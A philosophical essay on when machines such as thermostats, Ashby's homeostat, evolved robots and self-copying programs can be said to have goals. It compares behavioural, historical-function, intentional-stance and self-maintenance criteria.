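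The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the cyberneticians' definition was far too broad. *Philosophy of Science* (1950) printed his criticism together with a reply and his rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that under the 1943 definition of behaviour, even a static object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also imagined a ship pulling in a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The rope would correct any deviation on the way, and the torpedo would reach the ship. Every process ends somewhere, so if a goal need only be an end state, anything that comes to rest has reached its goal.

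The 1943 paper already contained a partial answer, since Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as active only if the object itself supplied the energy, which a towed torpedo does not. But Taylor could have given the torpedo its own engine and used the rope only to turn it back towards the ship whenever it strayed off course. It is hard to see why it should matter whether a rope or an electronic sensor guides the correction, so a consistent behaviourist should probably accept this torpedo as goal-directed.

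Taylor suspected, too, that people who name a machine's goal tacitly use their own purposes to pick it out. A torpedo that hits a ship also explodes and ends up on the sea bed, so why call the ship its goal? The behavioural answer works better here than in the rope example, because the torpedo changes course if the ship turns but not if the sea bed drops by fifty metres.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. One of their examples, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a human being or a mechanism was steering. In either case, an observer would find out what the car was doing by seeing whether it followed the man when he changed direction. They used the same words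 for people and machines because they held that the two do not differ as objects of scientific study.

Taylor answered that the driver, at least, knows what he is trying to do without having to watch the car. He proposed that behaviour is purposive when it comes from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. Perry had given a similar definition in his 1917 paper *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, where purpose depends on an action's agreement with what the agent expects.

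But Taylor used "belief" very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor would say the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Presumably the evidence for this belief is that he sat down. If sitting down can show a belief about a chair, Taylor needs some further reason to deny that a self-steering car has beliefs about the road.

The object sought can also be missing. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. With no mouse there to send it signals, the cat cannot be correcting its distance from one. A behaviourist can reply that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out, just as a thermostat with a broken heater still opens the tap in a bath that never reaches 37°C. This is reasonable, but it moves the goal from the world into the mechanism, so one has to ask what the mechanism is set to do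 as well as where the behaviour ends.

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different kind of objection in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. If a torpedo misses, its makers have failed, but nothing has gone badly for the torpedo. A machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism has to stay active to stay in existence, and so it needs things. Jonas argued that the cyberneticians had modelled an animal's senses and movements but left out the wanting that connects them.

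In *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, Kristina Šekrst (2026) defends Ashby against a later version of this objection. Šekrst argues that fungi have a simple kind of cognition, and uses Ashby's essential variables to explain how a system can have its own norms. When one of these variables passes its limit, the system reorganises itself, so the standard by which it succeeds or fails is inside the system and no outside goal is necessary.

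Šekrst is right that the standard is inside the system, but Jonas wanted to know why the standard should matter to the system. The homeostat's relays set its standard, and Ashby could have fitted ones that closed when the magnets were near the centre. The switches would then have kept stepping until the magnets stayed away from the centre, and the machine would have been no worse off. The lower limit on an animal's blood glucose is not arbitrary in this way, because the animal is worse off below it.

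### Kept because of its effect

A broken thermostat is a problem for any account of goal-directedness that looks only at behaviour. Suppose the lever jams with the gas tap shut. The bath now settles at room temperature, and returns to it whether someone pours in hot water or cold. The thermostat's owner would say that it was failing to hold the bath at 37°C, but the behaviour alone suggests that room temperature is the new goal.

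Philosophers who define a thing's function by its history can explain why the owner is right. Ruth Millikan developed the best-known account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing's proper function is the effect of its ancestors that explains why they were copied. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts left offspring because of the pumping. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so we can say that something is wrong with it. Likewise, manufacturers kept making thermostats of this type because they held baths at a set temperature.

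On the historical account, a state is a goal if the mechanism was kept or copied because it produced that state. This isn't sufficient, since not everything with a function pursues a goal. A polar bear's white fur hides it from seals, but the fur doesn't act to keep the bear hidden. The historical account works better alongside the behavioural test, which shows whether a mechanism steers towards something. The mechanism's history can then show which of its results it was kept or copied for producing.

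Millikan's basic definition requires copying, and the homeostat makes no copies. In 2017 Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, extended the account to cover things that selection retains without reproducing them, such as connections between nerve cells. Some connections persist while competing ones disappear. On Garson's account, a connection can have the function of doing whatever caused the brain to keep it.

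This extension may cover too much. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet few people would say that hardness has the function of resisting the waves. To exclude such cases, Garson required a population whose members affect each other's chances of survival. A hard rock's survival does not make its neighbours wear away faster, whereas the survival of one nerve connection can reduce another's chances.

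The homeostat is a borderline case under this rule. The machine kept its final wiring because that wiring held the magnets away from the relays, which seems to be what Garson required. A stable wiring also affects the chances of the other 390,624 combinations, because it stops the switches from trying them. But the combinations are possible positions of the same four switches, so they cannot exist side by side as nerve connections do. The machine uses one at a time and changes it only when it fails.

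Even if we count this as selection, the historical account gives the wiring the goal of keeping the magnets within about 45 degrees of the centre, not of returning them to it. The relays close at about 45 degrees, so a wiring that brought the magnets to rest at 20 degrees would have lasted just as long. By the behavioural test, the goal is instead the resting point. The two approaches also differ for Battle's light-seeking robot. Some settings made it spin on the spot and others made it circle the lamp, but both kinds lasted because they passed the same test. By the historical account they share a goal, although the robot behaved very differently under each.

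Suppose some parts swept off a bench happen to land as a second homeostat, identical to the first down to the position of every switch. If an operator pushes the magnets on both machines in the same way, the magnets return along the same paths. If he reverses the same connection on both, the machines step through the same wirings. Yet by the historical account, only the first machine's wiring has a goal.

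Philosophers know this problem from Donald Davidson's 1987 example, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact double of a man standing nearby. Many take such cases to refute the historical account, because the man and his double would behave alike despite their different histories. Millikan accepted the account's consequence that the double has no goals. She could point out that many ordinary categories depend on history. For example, a perfectly forged banknote is still a forgery, even if no bank could detect it.

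This reply is consistent, but it means that no examination of a machine can reveal its goal unless we also know where the machine came from. For programs that evolve in a computer, that information can be complete. Lenski and colleagues, for example, had a record of every ancestor of their EQU programs. The homeostat that fell off the bench would lack the original machine's kind of history only until someone disturbed it enough to make it reject one wiring and keep another.

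A more realistic problem for the historical account arises whenever something new evolves. When a mutation first makes a robot controller drive to the charging area, the mutation has not yet been copied because of that effect, so returning to charge is not yet a goal. It is a goal for the controller's descendants, even though they may behave in exactly the same way. Defenders of the historical account can accept this, but the distinction doesn't help anyone predict what the first robot will do when its battery runs low.

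### When goals help to predict

From the early 1970s Dennett argued that a system has goals if one can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly to achieve them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, rarely knows its code but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett thought it a mistake to look for a deeper fact that decides whether a system really has goals.

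Dennett's account handles the rock in the bowl without any extra condition. He used the example of a lectern. We could predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to, but the supposition adds nothing because everybody already knows that lecterns stay put. Attributing a goal to the rock adds nothing either, because its weight and the slope of the bowl are enough to predict what it will do.

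Assuming a goal is more helpful with the homeostat. Working out from its mechanism what will happen after Ashby reverses a connection requires the position of every switch, the value of every component and a lot of calculation. Someone who assumes that the machine "tries" to keep its magnets near the centre can predict the outcome without any of this, though not which wiring the machine will settle on or how long it will take. But they will wrongly expect the machine to avoid releasing the hidden spring that Ashby imagined. Describing the homeostat by a goal is therefore useful when its magnets drift gradually towards their limits, but misleading when danger comes suddenly.

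In Samengo's account, goal-directedness depends even more on the observer. Her example is a gas in two chambers joined by a small door. An imaginary demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and closes it for those coming from the left, so the gas ends up in the left chamber whatever its starting arrangement. An observer who leaves out the demon could say, fairly accurately, that the gas wants to shrink. If the observer includes the demon and its memory, all the information about the starting arrangement is preserved, and there is no goal to describe.

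Some descriptions are still better than others. Samengo adds that if the demon stops working at weekends, the observer who believes in a shrinking gas will start to make mistakes and need a better model. Seeing intentions behind everything also leads to poor predictions.

Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer's limitations. A being that could calculate the path of every molecule would never need to mention goals, so the homeostat would have a goal for us but not for that being. Dennett replied that the being would miss a real pattern. In his example, someone telephones a stockbroker to order shares. The caller could have dialled with a different finger or used other words, and the broker would still have bought the same shares. Calculating one call in full detail does not reveal that all the others would have had the same result. The homeostat has a pattern of this kind,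 because many different wirings lead to the same resting place.

Dennett's position is close to the behavioural one, since both rely on an end state that stays the same while the details vary. It differs most in what he said about people. John Searle and others have argued that machines' goals are only derived from ours, whereas ours are original. Dennett asked them to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect him while he is frozen inside it. The robot must find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years, so it will need to form plans that its builder never considered. All its goals still derive from the builder's wish to survive.

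Dennett then pointed out that human beings are in much the same position. Natural selection shaped our ancestors in ways that preserved their genes, as the builder designs the robot to preserve him. If we dismiss the robot's goals because they came from an earlier process, we must dismiss our own for the same reason.

This is a strong argument against the idea that being built or selected disqualifies a machine, but it does not show that the robot has everything we have. Searle thought that consciousness sets us apart, and selection might have given us feelings of thirst and fear even if the robot's builder gave it nothing similar. Dennett did not accept that consciousness was a separate ingredient of this sort, but the comparison with genes doesn't settle that dispute.

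### Systems that maintain themselves

A more constructive form of Jonas's objection, now held by many biologists and philosophers, is that goals belong to systems that produce and maintain themselves. A user or designer decides what a hammer, a thermostat or an engine is for. In an organism, the parts produce things that help to maintain the whole, and they can keep working only within it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, credit Daniel Nicholson with stating this contrast clearly in 2013, and Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, follows it through the twentieth century.

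This organisational answer is attractive because it explains why some end states matter and others don't, without relying on an observer or on records of the past. A bacterium that stops taking in nutrients eventually falls apart, so nutrients are good for it, whoever is watching and however it came to exist. Davidson's double would have goals from the moment the lightning struck, because it would immediately need to breathe.

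Di Paolo, who has done much to develop this answer, finds a gap in Ashby's idea of an essential variable. If an animal can survive when a variable leaves its limits, it is unclear in what sense the variable is essential. Ashby partly answers this by requiring the wiring to change before the variable reaches a fatal value, which implies an inner limit that triggers change and an outer one that kills. The homeostat has only the inner limit, because its magnets can swing as far as they will go without destroying anything.

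In a 2005 paper, Di Paolo also argued that self-maintenance alone is not enough for a system to have goals. A system that only maintains itself is either alive or dead, with nothing in between, so nothing can be getting worse for it. It must also register when it is approaching the limit of what it can survive, and act to move away from that limit.

One of Di Paolo's own experiments shows how close a robot can come. He treated the activity of each neuron in a simulated robot as an essential variable. When a neuron's activity rose or fell beyond set limits, its connections began to change. The robots evolved, with only normal sensors, to approach lights and keep their neurons within these limits. When Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, the robot went the wrong way, its neurons left their limits, and its connections started to change. Eventually it approached lights again.

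This is a better homeostat, since no part of the robot checked whether it was approaching a light. Evolution had linked neural stability to light-seeking, two otherwise unrelated things, so the robot's neurons were stable only when it sought light successfully. But by the organisational criterion the robot still has no goal of its own, because neither overactive neurons nor a failure to find another light would threaten its existence.

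In *Life after Ashby* (2010), Tom Froese and John Stewart criticised Ashby on a more basic point. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. Froese and Stewart thought this was the wrong model of life, because a homeostat can rest indefinitely once it is stable, whereas an organism that reaches equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. They argued that organisms have to be active even when nothing disturbs them, and that this activity, not an outside designer, must determine the limits they stay within.

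Deacon has tried to explain how the simplest system of this kind could arise. Hamidi and Deacon think that a learning machine that gets its reward from an engineer has only borrowed norms, and that adding a bonus for curiosity just replaces one human objective with another. They do not think evolution fully explains an animal's norms either, because evolution requires things that already persist and reproduce, so it cannot explain how the first such things arose.

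Hamidi and Deacon propose starting with a hypothetical structure called an autogen, which couples two chemical processes. In one, catalysts speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would use up its materials and stop. But the catalysts also produce the material for the container, and the container keeps the catalysts together. If the container breaks, the catalysts become active again and rebuild it. Hamidi and Deacon regard the autogen as a minimal agent because it can succeed or fail at persisting. They describe such agency as necessary for a theory of human agency but far from sufficient.

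Hamidi and Deacon argue that a molecule such as DNA carries no information without a system that can read it, and that this system must have come first. Their argument is relevant to self-copying programs, which depend on a processor to read their instructions and a power supply to keep the computer's memory intact. The programs did not make this hardware and could not repair it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that Ashby's kind of stability is too broad a criterion, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all display stable or recurrent behaviour. They distinguish four properties that others conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that make it work, and goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions for its own continued existence. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.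 It is open-ended if it can change what its future survival will depend on. A system can therefore be goal-directed without being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson also say that having internal ends does not by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

The most obvious objection to the organisational answer is that animals pursue goals that do nothing to maintain them. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies. A person on hunger strike risks death for a purpose. Defenders can reply that the lineage maintains itself and the salmon is only a part of it. They can also count habits and ways of life as self-maintaining, an option Di Paolo has explored, because these too persist by being carried on.

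Both replies are plausible, but they make it harder to deny that machines have goals. A population of replicators renews itself when individual copies are damaged, and one could describe a robot's routine as a habit. One can exclude these cases only by insisting again that the computer and the engineers do the maintenance. The organisational answer would also have to attribute goals to a machine that built and repaired its own parts, so it rules out goals in present machines but not in all possible machines.

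Stefano Franchi defends Ashby by questioning whether organisms are as autonomous as Ashby's critics assume. He reads Ashby as claiming that adaptation to the environment governs every aspect of life, which makes living things "heteronomous", or governed by something outside them. *Homeostats for the 21st Century* (2013) describes his computer simulations of the homeostat, with its random switching. Franchi found that Ashby's claims about adaptation needed weakening slightly but held up overall, and he suggested extending the method to virtual robots. If he is right about life, the difference between an organism and a homeostat is smaller than Jonas thought, because organisms have less of the autonomy that the machine lacks. The simulations support Ashby's account of his machine, but they cannot show whether animals work in the same way, which is a question for biologists.

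### The four criteria applied

The table applies the criteria to the bath's thermostat, the homeostat after it has settled, Floreano and Mondada's recharging robot, and one of the replicators that arose from random code.

| | Holds or reaches an end state | Kept because of that effect | Goal helps to predict it | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, through its makers; no if assembled by chance | Slightly | No |
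| Homeostat | Yes, for gradual disturbances | Disputed, since its wirings form no population | Yes, for gradual disturbances | No |
| Evolved robot | Yes | Yes, because recharging let it score more points | Yes | No |
| Self-copying program | Barely, since it corrects no errors | Yes, once copies of it have spread | Slightly for one copy, more for the population | No |

The robot does best, because someone who knows that it recharges when its battery is low can predict a turn towards the lamp without working through about a hundred connection strengths. But the robot does not maintain itself, although its battery makes it look as if it does. The battery was only simulated, and an empty one ended the trial without harming the robot.

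Several of the disagreements behind the table are about facts. Experimenters can test whether Battle's circling robot returns to the lamp from positions he did not try, and whether a wiring lasted because of what it did or because nothing had disturbed it yet. They can also measure how much attributing a goal improves a prediction. Biologists can investigate how far animals adapt by random change, as Franchi's reading of Ashby implies they do, and chemists may one day make an autogen or show why nobody can.

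The dispute over the homeostat that fell off the bench is about the meaning of the word "goal". Millikan and Nagel could agree on how each of the two machines came to exist and on everything both would ever do, and still disagree about whether the second one had a goal, so no experiment could settle the question. Much of the argument over whether a robot must maintain itself before it can have a goal is also about the word's meaning, since both sides agree that present robots do not maintain themselves.

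The choice of word still matters because people draw conclusions from it. A torpedo has nothing at stake, yet it will follow a ship that turns. Deciding on organisational grounds that a machine has no goals of its own therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to divert or stop. The behavioural test is the relevant one for that question, but passing it is not enough to establish whether stopping the machine would be bad for the machine.

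None of the four criteria shows, on its own, that a machine has experiences. A thermostat holds a temperature, but hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold. Hearts and polar bears' fur have functions without feeling anything. Predicting a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win works just as well if the program feels nothing. Self-maintenance is the most tempting of the four to treat as a sign of experience, and Jonas did think that life and inner concern go together, but he had to argue for that separately. Hamidi and Deacon tie agency closely to self-maintenance, but they complain that people confuse agency with consciousness, and they claim only agency for their autogen.
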